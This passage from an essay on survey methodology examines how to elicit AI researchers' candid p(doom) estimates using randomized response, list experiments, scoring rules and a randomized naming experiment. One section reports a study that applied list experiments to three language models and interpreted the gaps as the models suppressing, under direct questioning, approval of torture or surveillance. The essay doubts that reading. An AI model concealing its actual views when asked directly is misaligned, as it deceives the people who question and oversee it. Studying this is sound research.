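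Randomized answers also reveal some information about each respondent. A manager who finds an employee's "yes" should raise the probability that the employee's estimate is above 10% from 30% to about 56%. Giving respondents more privacy always makes the survey less informative. If q were 0.6, a "yes" would raise that probability only to 39%, but the standard error would grow to 11 points.

*Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* (Höglinger and Diekmann, 2017) describes a newer version, the crosswise model, which needs no cards. Respondents read a sensitive question together with a harmless one, such as whether their mother's birthday is in January or February, and say only whether their two answers are the same or different. The calculation is the same as Warner's, with the share of mothers born in those months (about one sixth) in place of q. Neither "same" nor "different"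 sounds like an admission. The mother's birthday is a sensible choice because an employer already has the employee's own on file.

These methods estimate how many people are above 10%, but a similar method can estimate the average p(doom). Each researcher could add a random whole number from 0 to 40 to their p(doom) in percent and report only the sum. The random numbers average 20, so the organizers would subtract 20 from the average sum. If private estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, 500 answers would give a standard error of about 1.0 points, slightly more than the 0.9 without the added noise. However, very high or low sums reveal more about the private estimate. Someone who reports 95 must hold at least 55%, and someone who reports 3 can hold at most 3%. Subtracting 20 also doesn't recover the median.

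### Hiding an answer in a count

In a list experiment on p(doom), half of the researchers might count how many of four harmless statements, such as "I reviewed papers for a conference this year", are true of them. The other half would do the same with a fifth statement added, "I put the risk of extinction from AI above 10%". If the averages are 1.8 for the short list and 2.1 for the long one, the difference of 0.3 gives an estimate that 30% of researchers put the risk above 10%.

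This calculation assumes that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people answer the others, and that people count the sensitive statement honestly. The first assumption would fail if reading about extinction made some researchers more likely to agree that they worry about their work's effect on society.

The second is most likely to fail at the ends of the scale. A researcher for whom all five statements are true would reveal a p(doom) above 10% by answering "five", and might say "four" instead, which is called a ceiling effect. A floor effect arises when none of the statements is true and the researcher avoids answering "zero" because it would reveal a p(doom) of 10% or less. An AI company's employees might worry about revealing a high estimate, and people at a safety workshop about revealing a low one. Organizers can reduce both problems by choosing harmless statements that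 are rarely all true or all false of the same person.

List experiments are even noisier than randomized response. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, an estimate of 30% would have a 95% interval of about 18% to 42%. If the same 1,000 people were asked directly, the interval would be about 27% to 33%.

In a double list experiment, everyone gets two lists of different harmless statements, and the sensitive statement is added to the first list for half of the respondents and to the second for the rest. Each list gives an estimate, and averaging the two roughly halves the variance. Aksoy, Carpenter and Sansone (2022), in *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People*, used this design on an attitude, which is closer to a p(doom) than a past crime is. They estimated that 73% of Americans would be comfortable with a transgender manager,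 and that direct questions understated negative opinion by six to seven percentage points. They had no way to check whether the list estimate or the direct one was right.

### Known offenders and a secret ballot

In most tests of these techniques, researchers ask one group directly and another indirectly, and if more people in the second group admit to something bad, they conclude that the technique made people more honest. This "more is better" assumption is reasonable when everyone wants to hide the same answer. But with p(doom), some people may hide high estimates and others low ones, so matching results from a direct question and a list experiment would not prove that nobody had lied.

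A 2005 review of 35 years of research by Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues found that randomized response raised reports of stigmatized behavior by 11 percentage points on average, according to *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025). But the results varied widely, and the review counted only six published studies that could check individual answers on sensitive topics, according to *More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018).

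More such studies have appeared since. The table combines figures that Bursztyn and colleagues collected with those from a Mississippi election, which I describe below.

| Who answered, and about what | True share | Direct question | Randomized response | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People caught committing benefit fraud | 100% | 25% | 43% and 49% (two versions) | – |
| People convicted of minor offences | 100% | 58% | 60% | – |
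| Unemployed people who received benefits | 100% | 87% | 85% | – |
| Mississippi voters who opposed an amendment | 65% | 40% | 63% | 44% |
| Ugandan firms that evaded tax | 43% | 9% | 30% | 20% |
| British people who did not vote in 2017 | 13% | 10% | – | 14% |

The people in the first row had all committed social security fraud, and their interviewers did not know that the authorities had caught them. *A comparison of randomized response, CASAQ, and direct questioning* (van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues, 2000) found that randomized response nearly doubled the rate of admission but still missed about half of the fraud. Replacing the interviewer with a computer didn't help. Only 19% admitted fraud that way, though the group had just 47 people.

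For *Asking Sensitive Questions*, Wolter and Preisendörfer (2013) conducted 552 face-to-face interviews with people convicted by a court. About four in ten denied having been convicted, with or without randomized response. Since the technique helped with another group of known offenders but not with this one, its effect on AI researchers is hard to predict.

A 1981 study by Tracy and Fox is more relevant to p(doom) because participants gave a number. In Bursztyn and colleagues' figures, people who answered directly reported an average of 1.02 arrests when records showed 1.78, and those who answered under randomized response reported 0.77 when records showed 1.45. The first group therefore reported 57% of its arrests and the second 53%, so the technique did not make the numbers more accurate.

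The best result for randomized response comes from Mississippi, where voters in November 2011 rejected a constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A poll the day before had found 44% of likely voters opposed, but 58% voted "no". For *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (2016), Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro later surveyed 2,655 people by telephone in 19 counties where 65% had voted "no". State records showed that everyone in the sample had voted, but not how they voted.

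Among people who gave a direct "yes" or "no", 40% said they had voted "no". In the randomized version, respondents tossed a coin and said "yes" if it came up heads or if they had voted "yes". About 32% said "no". Only half of the "no" voters should have got tails and said "no", so doubling that share gives an estimate of 63%, which is almost exactly right. The list experiment was much less accurate, with averages of 2.11 and 1.54 that imply 56% voted "yes" and 44% "no".

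It is unclear whether privacy explains the coin method's success. The coin protected only "yes" answers, so anyone who said "no" revealed that they had not voted "yes", which is what people were hiding. Some respondents may have said "no" because the question confused them. In a practice round about whether they had voted at all, "yes" was the right answer for everybody, whatever the coin showed, yet about 8% said "no". If the same share had said "no" to the main question regardless of their vote, the corrected estimate would be about 51%. Rosenfeld and colleagues doubt this explanation, because counties with more wrong answers in the practice round did not have higher estimates of the "no" vote.

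Some people also seemed not to have tossed the coin properly. Of those willing to reveal their first toss, 65% reported heads. If the extra heads came from people who never tossed a coin, the estimate falls to 55%, which is still better than the estimate from the direct question.

In a survey of p(doom), a forced "yes" protects only people with high estimates, so it would not help a safety researcher who wanted to hide a low one. Warner's original method and the crosswise model protect both answers, which suits a subject where people can feel pressure to report either a high or a low estimate.

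### Admissions from people with nothing to admit

An estimate can be close to the truth because false negatives (people denying what they did) cancel out false positives (people appearing to admit to something they never did). Höglinger and Diekmann tested for false positives by asking 1,685 members of a German online panel about things that hardly anyone in the panel could have experienced. When asked directly, none of 548 people said they had received a donated organ, and two of 547 said they had had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. The crosswise model estimates were 8% for organ donation receipt and 5% for Chagas disease.

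In the same survey, the crosswise estimate for excessive drinking was 12 percentage points higher than the direct one. Some or all of that difference could be false positives, since the method also produced false positives when it was used to estimate how many respondents had received an organ. Earlier studies would have counted the higher estimate as a success.

Random answers are enough to produce this error. People who tick "same" or "different" without thinking choose each about half the time, and the formula then treats half of them as having the trait. If a share r of respondents answer at random and the rest are honest, the estimate is

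(1 − r)π + r/2

If the true share is 2% and 10% of people answer at random, the estimate is 1.8% + 5% = 6.8%, more than three times the true share. People who rushed through the instructions could have answered at random, but Höglinger and Diekmann found no single cause that explained all the false positives.

The error depends on how common the trait is, because random answers pull every estimate towards 50%. If 47% of AI researchers put the risk above 10%, the same carelessness would barely change the result. But if only 5% put the risk above 50%, the estimate would be 9.5%, and a newspaper could report almost twice the true share of researchers who expect extinction.

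To measure both kinds of error, Höglinger and Jann recruited 6,505 people on Mechanical Turk for an online survey in which participants could win $2 in a dice game and could cheat. In one game the researchers could see who had cheated. In the other, participants had to predict a roll, and the researchers could only calculate how many had cheated from the laws of chance. Everyone then answered a question about whether they had cheated.

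In the game with visible cheating, 4% of the people asked directly had cheated, and the direct estimate was also 4%. In the crosswise group, 6% had cheated, but the estimate was 14%. In the prediction game, where about a quarter of participants cheated, the estimate was 2% from the direct question and 15% from the crosswise model. The crosswise estimate is much closer to the true rate, but probably in part because some people answered at random. If random answers account for the whole overestimate in the first game, about 18% of people answered at random, and the same share would account for nine of the 15 points in the second. Two other versions of randomized response did no better than the direct question.

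The Ugandan tax study shows the same problem. Both indirect techniques gave overall rates closer to the true 43% than the direct question did, but they were slightly worse at separating firms that evaded tax from those that did not. In the British election study, the list experiment's 14% was closer to the true 13% than the direct question's 10%, but its answers were less accurate overall. Bursztyn and colleagues report that some respondents apparently gave a plausible count without really working through the list.

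### Honest people who refuse to say "yes"

A chance device can also make estimates too low. Suppose an employee with a p(doom) of 2% must answer "yes" to the statement "my estimate is above 10%" because of a coin toss. The employee knows the answer only reflects the toss, but may still say "no" out of worry that a manager would take a "yes" as the employee's real view.

*When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports this effect in a series of nine experiments. In one, participants graded their own tests. Of those asked directly, 61% had cheated and 27% admitted it. Of those asked through randomized response, 55% had cheated, but the estimate was only 3%. In another experiment, the estimated share of people who had lied about their location was −26%. The formula can produce this impossible result if enough people don't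 follow the coin-flip instruction to say "yes". With a fair coin, at least half of the respondents should say "yes" even if nobody has lied. If only 37% do, the estimate is (0.37 − 0.5)/0.5, or −26%.

The effect disappeared when the behavior was desirable, or when the researchers merely described it that way. John and colleagues conclude that people feared others would misread an innocent answer as an admission. A small change to the procedure addressed this fear and reduced the problem.

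Distrust of the technique adds to the problem. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Coutts and Jann in which at least 79% of people in every randomized response condition said they fully understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the technique to give them complete anonymity. AI researchers would probably follow the mathematics more easily than most people, but they might also notice that a "yes" is still evidence that they hold a high estimate.

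The technique did better in the laboratory. Blume, Lai and Lim, in *Eliciting Private Information with Noise*, turned Warner's method into a game and found that participants told the truth significantly more often with randomization than without it. Players presumably understand the consequences of each answer better than an employee who has to guess how a manager would react.

### The size of the bias and the sample needed to find it

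Noisy techniques are not worth using if people rarely distort their answers to sensitive questions. Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with 264 list experiments and found that the bias is typically under ten percentage points. Direct questions gave figures 3.5 points lower on average where researchers had expected people to hide something, according to the paper's *Errata*, and 12 points higher where they had expected exaggeration.

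The size of the bias varied widely by topic. People overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by about 14 points and underreported selling their votes by about eight, but Blair and colleagues found almost no bias in questions about racial or religious prejudice. The bias was largest where an unwelcome answer could bring punishment. Employees of AI companies don't risk being imprisoned by their employer for an unwelcome answer, but losing a job would be a heavier penalty than embarrassment in front of an interviewer.

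Blair and colleagues measure bias as the gap between a direct question and a list experiment, rather than against the truth, so they underestimate the bias whenever the list experiment doesn't remove all of it. In Mississippi, that gap was only about four points, even though the direct question was wrong by 25 points.

Even if list experiments are unbiased, they need very large samples. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment's estimate has about 14 times the variance of a direct question's, so a list experiment would need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. The direct question is the better choice unless its bias exceeds 5.6 percentage points in a study of 1,000 people, or 3.9 points in a study of 2,000. By this standard, 98 of the 264 list experiments were small enough that a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth.

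On Blair and colleagues' assumptions, a study would need about 2,800 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of ten percentage points, or about 1,500 with a double list. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had 2,778 respondents. Detecting a bias of five points would require about 11,000, more than half the researchers AI Impacts could reach by email.

Randomized response needs fewer respondents than a list experiment. Detecting a drop from 47% to 37% between anonymous and named answers would take about 970 people in each group if the anonymous group used Warner's method with q = 0.75, compared with 380 if that group answered directly. That is feasible for a survey of the whole field but not for one of a single company's safety team.

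### A list experiment on language models

No researcher appears to have used randomized response or list experiments to measure people's beliefs about AI risk, though a small study may exist. The closest work, *Hidden Topics*, applied list experiments to three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5). The short list had two true statements, such as "Dolphins are mammals", and two false ones. The long list added a statement that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike can sometimes be justified. Each model received each list 100 times and answered only with how many statements it agreed with.

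Adding the statement on mass surveillance raised the average count for all three models. Adding the other three statements also raised it for Claude and Gemini. When asked directly, Claude gave no approving answers on any of the four statements, and Gemini and GPT-5 gave them only on surveillance. The paper interprets the difference as a sign that direct questions suppress approval.

The harmless statements did little to hide a model's answer, however. Any model that knows basic science should count two of them as true, so a count of three reveals its answer to the fifth statement. The difference may therefore come from the question format rather than concealment. There is also no record of what a model "really" approves of. The study is more useful for its control test, which added the statement "The Sun rises in the West" and found no change in the counts. A survey of AI researchers could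 include a similar statement to check for false positives.

### Why a private probability has no record

Nobody can check these techniques against a record of p(doom), because none exists. The Mississippi vote was anonymous, but it was an act with consequences, so researchers could treat its result as the fact they wanted to recover. An anonymous vote on p(doom) would not provide such a record, because it would only collect more reported probabilities.

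Behavior is a poor substitute for knowing someone's true estimate. A person with a p(doom) of 5% may leave an AI company on principle, while a person with a p(doom) of 50% may stay in the hope of making the technology safer. People may save little for retirement because they expect extinction soon, because they expect abundance soon, or because their mortgage payments are high.

Survey designers could test the techniques by asking AI researchers about a fact that can be checked, such as whether they signed *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories are public. This would show whether respondents follow the instructions, but not whether they are honest about p(doom), since people have no reason to hide a signature that anyone can look up.

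An experiment could come closer by giving people a probability to report. Participants might watch balls being drawn from an urn, privately work out a 30% chance that the next one is red, and then report it to an audience that wants to hear 5%. The experimenters would know roughly what each participant believed, so they could measure how much each technique reduces the bias toward the audience's preferred answer. But participants would have held that belief for only a few minutes, and their careers would not depend on it.

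## Designing an elicitation that reduces social pressure

People are most likely to give candid estimates if they have no audience to please, so an organizer who wants candor would remove the audience for every participant. Measuring how much attaching names changes the estimates requires keeping an audience for some participants and comparing their answers with everyone else's. Nearly all the evidence for either design comes from people other than AI researchers or from questions other than p(doom).

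### A survey for candid estimates

The people who read the answers are an audience too, as Bensinger was for his respondents. A university survey center or a polling company with no stake in AI should therefore collect the estimates, and nobody who hires or funds AI researchers should see an individual form. Outsiders cost money and may write questions that researchers misunderstand. They could test their questions as AI Impacts does, by having people say aloud what they think each one means.

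A web form is better than an interview, since graduates reported sensitive facts about their studies most accurately on the web. But if everyone gets a private link, as in the AI Impacts surveys, the organizers can match answers to names. Instead, a mailing company could send out single-use codes without recording who received which, and the survey center could accept any valid code without learning whose it was. A separate form could handle payment. Nobody would then know who had replied, so reminders would have to go to everyone, but sending none would be worse. In 2022, AI Impacts' response rate rose from 8–9% to about 17% after it sent several reminders.

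The invitation should mention the future of AI but not extinction, so that worried people have no special reason to open it. Some respondents may feel misled when extinction comes up, so the first page should tell them that they can skip any question. That page should also name the sponsor truthfully. Changing the logo had no clear effect on AI Impacts' response rates, so a neutral sponsor may not attract more people, but it could still change how they answer. If every willing funder has taken a side on AI risk, two from opposite sides could pay for the survey together.

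AI Impacts also suggests paying some researchers much more than its usual $50 to find out how non-response affects the results. If a random tenth were offered $300, replied twice as often as the rest and gave the same estimates, it would be less likely that people who ignore smaller offers hold very different views.

Respondents should enter a number before they see anyone else's, because Estimize's average forecasts were usually more accurate when users couldn't see other people's forecasts. The form should have separate fields for a respondent's independent impression and all-things-considered estimate. The extra field takes little time, but some people won't be able to separate the two estimates and will enter the same number twice.

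A list of answers can make some of them look normal. An empty box that accepts decimals avoids this, though it leads to a few typing errors. If the software requires a list, the list should have as many options above 90% as below 10%, though people who want to seem moderate may then pick 50%. Percentages may also be a poor format for tiny risks, since the public gives much lower answers in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that the format explains its median of 5%, because a researcher who believed 0.0001% would naturally enter 0% or 1%. The form could show the equivalent odds beside each answer, such as "1 in 20" beside 5%, and let respondents correct what they typed. The odds might themselves push people towards lower numbers, so only a random half of respondents should see them.

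Anonymous respondents may answer carelessly. Asking them to explain their estimate in a sentence would slow them down, but colleagues might recognize the writer, so the survey center should store the explanations separately from the numbers. It should publish individual answers only in broad bands, such as "under 2%" or "50% or more", and with few background details, so that nobody has a unique profile. Outside researchers will have to trust the center's calculation of the mean, because they can't calculate it exactly from the bands.

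To track changes of opinion, the center has to recognize the same person in later surveys. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has collected forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025, does this. In spring 2026 it repeated a question about how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where electricity ranks at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters took part both times. Among them, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, a rise that newcomers or dropouts can't explain. Matching the answers also showed that 15% of participants had moved up and 11% had moved down by more than a point, which the averages alone don't show.

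A p(doom) survey could match each person's answers across rounds through a persistent pseudonym that the respondent invents and the center never connects to a name. People who forget their pseudonym would drop out of the comparison. A series of answers is also easier to trace to a person than a single answer, so the center should publish changes only for large groups.

Randomized response would protect people who distrust all these arrangements, but it makes the results less precise. Suppose 300 experts say whether their p(doom) is above 10%, and the true share is 30%. Under Warner's method with q = 0.75, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, versus 2.6 for a direct question. Even if Warner's method made everyone honest, the direct question would usually come closer to the truth unless dishonesty shifted its result by more than five points. For a list experiment with 300 people, the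 threshold is about ten points, and Blair and colleagues typically found smaller biases. Validation studies have also found that many people misunderstand or distrust such techniques. Such methods are worth considering when several thousand people will answer, a yes-or-no question is enough and someone could lose a job for answering honestly. For a few hundred experts, a direct question on an anonymous form is usually better.

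### Paying for answers that nobody can check

A flat fee pays people whether or not they think hard or tell the truth. Economists have designed ways to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers, mostly by comparing each person's answer with other people's. The simplest pays two people if their answers match. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx in a picture does better to label it "lynx", because the other person probably doesn't know the species. A researcher who earned money for matching a colleague's p(doom) would likewise have a reason to enter a common answer such as 5% or 10%.

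*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good track records into two groups and paying people more the closer they come to the other group's median. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and report honestly, their best guess at its median is also their best guess at the truth. The 2022 tournament on extinction risk used this method for its long-run questions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends using such scores to supplement ordinary accuracy scores.

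To test the method for their 2021 paper, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people to different scoring rules and asked them to forecast quantities such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices a few weeks ahead. People who could win $100 through reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those scored against the actual outcomes, and more accurate than those whose prizes depended on chance. However, the people in the reciprocal scoring group were predicting superforecasters' forecasts, not one another's. They had good reason to expect superforecasters to be close to the truth, but AI researchers may not expect that of one another's public estimates.

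Karger and colleagues also model a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize. If p is the forecaster's own estimate, m is the number they expect from other people, and α and π are the weights on truth and prize, the best number to report is

r = (αp + πm) / (α + π)

This formula is the same as the one for a researcher who wants an audience's approval, except that the answer the forecaster expects from the others replaces the number the audience favors. If the forecaster expects no bias from the others, m equals p and the forecaster reports honestly. But suppose a researcher believes 20% and expects the others to say 5% for fear of sounding alarmist. With α = π = 1, the researcher reports 12.5%. If the organizers offer a larger prize, so that π = 4, the researcher reports 8%. When both groups reason this way, their medians may agree closely, and the organizers could mistake a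 shared bias for accuracy.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge this danger and argue that forecasters won't expect bias from people with strong track records. That argument is stronger for oil prices than for extinction, which nobody has a track record of forecasting. The method also gives forecasters a reason to ignore information that the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams to reduce this problem: if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a piece of information, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one will. But an AI company employee may base an estimate on confidential tests of an unreleased model, which even a large team of outsiders can't find.

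Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 to avoid rewarding people for choosing the most popular answer. Respondents answer a multiple-choice question and also predict what share of people will choose each option. The score for an answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares. An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

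| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| My p(doom) is above 10% | 40% | 25% | 0.47 |
| My p(doom) is 10% or less | 60% | 75% | −0.22 |

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A researcher who puts the risk above 10% will therefore expect "above 10%" to be a more common answer than the average respondent predicts, and one who puts it lower will expect the same of "10% or less". Both expect to score best by answering honestly, provided everyone else does too.

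If people hide their views, the truth serum can give a dishonest answer a higher score than an honest one. Suppose a worried researcher expects only 20% of respondents to admit to a p(doom) above 10%, but thinks the average prediction of that share will be 30%. The researcher then expects a score of −0.41 for admitting to a p(doom) above 10% and 0.13 for denying it.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the Bayesian truth serum by asking people which names and terms they recognized from a list in which a third of the items were invented. In an experiment with 133 people, the experimenters told some participants that the scoring rewarded honesty and that the top third would win $25. These participants claimed to recognize fewer of the invented items than people whose $25 depended on chance, even when the experimenters also paid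 10 cents per item recognized.

Lehmann objects that most tests of the truth serum show only that people are more honest after being told that honest answers score higher, whether or not anyone calculates the scores. Weaver and Prelec also ran an experiment without telling people this, and participants claimed to recognize fewer invented items as they saw their scores from question to question. But respondents need many questions to learn this way, and a p(doom) survey may have only one or two. The organizers could tell respondents that honest answers score higher, but they can't guarantee it, because the scores also depend on how everyone else responds.

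Paying people based on their answers can even make them less honest. Lehmann describes an experiment with a related method in which players of a repeated game soon coordinated on false reports that earned them more, while people on fixed pay were more truthful. After reviewing more than 25 methods, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend using them yet. A flat fee is therefore the better choice for a p(doom) survey. The survey can still ask respondents to predict their colleagues' median estimate, without paying for accuracy. If most respondents predict 5% and the actual median is 15%, they are underestimating the risk their colleagues report anonymously.

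### When a predicted vote looks like a probability

Questions about what peers will say are also easy to misreport. In 2025 LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of its panelists would say then that each one best matched reality. The panel's later vote could settle the question, so the organizers could reward accurate answers. On average, the experts predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario, but the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

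A predicted share of votes is not a probability. One panelist might be sure that the evidence in 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. The second panelist could enter either 23%, the average of the possible shares, or 0%, the most likely share. Within two weeks of a reader pointing out the problem in November 2025, the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

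In spring 2026 LEAP asked a clearer question, again based on a vote. Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that does nearly all non-physical work better than strong professionals, at no more than five times the cost. The experts' median was 80%. This is a probability, but it concerns what panelists will say about AI. Neither form of the question would work for extinction, because no panelists would be alive to vote.

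### An experiment on being named

To measure how being named affects estimates, organizers should ask all participants to agree in advance that they may be assigned either to answer anonymously or to have their estimate published under their name. A computer would then assign each person at random before showing the question. Anyone unwilling to be named would have dropped out before the assignment, so refusals could not make the groups differ. The organizers would have to publish the named answers as promised, because failing to do so would give researchers a reason to distrust the next survey's promises.

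The people who agree to this design probably have the least to fear from being named. A tenured professor may be more willing to sign up than a junior employee of an AI company, so the experiment would probably understate how much being named affects estimates across the field. Organizers could ask those who decline for an anonymous estimate, which would at least show whether they are more worried than the participants.

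The analysis should use log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because a few very high answers can dominate an average of percentages. A rise of 0.5 in log-odds takes an estimate from 5% to about 8%, or from 50% to 62%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of δ by the usual statistical standards, each group needs about

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. With σ = 2 and δ = 0.5, that comes to about 250 people per group. If the average corresponds to 5%, a standard deviation of 2 means that roughly two-thirds of the answers lie between 0.7% and 28%. With a standard deviation of 2.5, each group would need about 390 people. The organizers must also decide beforehand what to do with answers of 0%, which have no finite log-odds. They could treat them as 0.1%, or use a test that only ranks the answers.

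Finding 500 participants should be possible. If 15% of researchers reply, as in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and a third of those accept that they might be named, the organizers would need to invite 10,000 people.

Attaching names to answers might lower company employees' estimates and raise safety researchers', leaving the overall average unchanged. The organizers should therefore randomize within each kind of employer and compare the results separately. Detecting the same shift among company employees, academics and safety researchers would take about 500 people of each kind, or 1,500 in total. The organizers should also compare the spread of answers, because people who adjust their estimates towards the same audience's view will give more similar answers. With 250 people per group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the standard deviation of the log-odds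 from 2 to just under 1.7, if the log-odds are roughly normally distributed.

A within-person version would need far fewer people. Everyone would answer twice, a few weeks apart, half of them anonymously first and half by name first. If the same person's two answers have a correlation of 0.8, about 50 participants would be enough to detect a shift of 0.5. Using both orders keeps researchers from mistaking the effect of news between sessions for an effect of answering by name.

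The first answer can influence the second. People may remember their number and repeat it, or come to believe what they have said in public. If half the participants repeat their first answer, a true shift of 0.5 will look like 0.25. The organizers could avoid this by comparing only first answers, but with 25 people in each group the standard error would be 0.57, larger than the shift they are looking for.

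Comparing a person's two answers also weakens privacy, because somebody has to link the anonymous answer to the named one. The anonymous answer is then confidential at best. Asking people what they would tell a journalist, as the doctors were asked what they would tell a patient, avoids the link but measures only what they predict they would say. For these reasons, separate groups are better if the organizers can find enough people.

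### Signs that the comparison has failed

Even people who agreed to accept either condition may withdraw when they learn that their names will appear, and the organizers must let them. Suppose 8% of the named group withdraw, and their log-odds would have averaged 2 points higher than those of the people who stay. The named group's average then falls by 0.16, about a third of the shift the experiment is designed to detect, even though nobody has changed an answer. If withdrawals differ between the groups, the organizers should report how much the missing answers could change the result.

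Some bunching at round numbers is normal, but a difference in bunching between the groups is a warning sign. If an extra 10% of the anonymous group enter 50% to finish quickly when they would otherwise have said 5%, the group's average log-odds rises by 0.29, which could be mistaken for an effect of anonymity. Leaving out every answer of 50% would also remove people who believe it, so the organizers should report the results with and without those answers.

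Both groups should also answer a few control questions on which no employer or colleague has a preferred answer, such as how many papers a conference will receive next year. If the named group answers these differently too, being named may be affecting how carefully people think, or how willing they are to give unusual numbers on any subject. A difference on only one control question would be weak evidence of this, because with ten independent questions and the usual 5% significance threshold, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a difference by luck.

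To check whether the promise of anonymity had any effect, the form could include a question that people probably do find risky to answer by name, such as whether their employer takes safety seriously enough. If both groups answer even this question the same way, participants may not have noticed which condition they were in, or may not have believed that the anonymous form was anonymous. Finding the same p(doom) in both groups would then be poor evidence that names make no difference.
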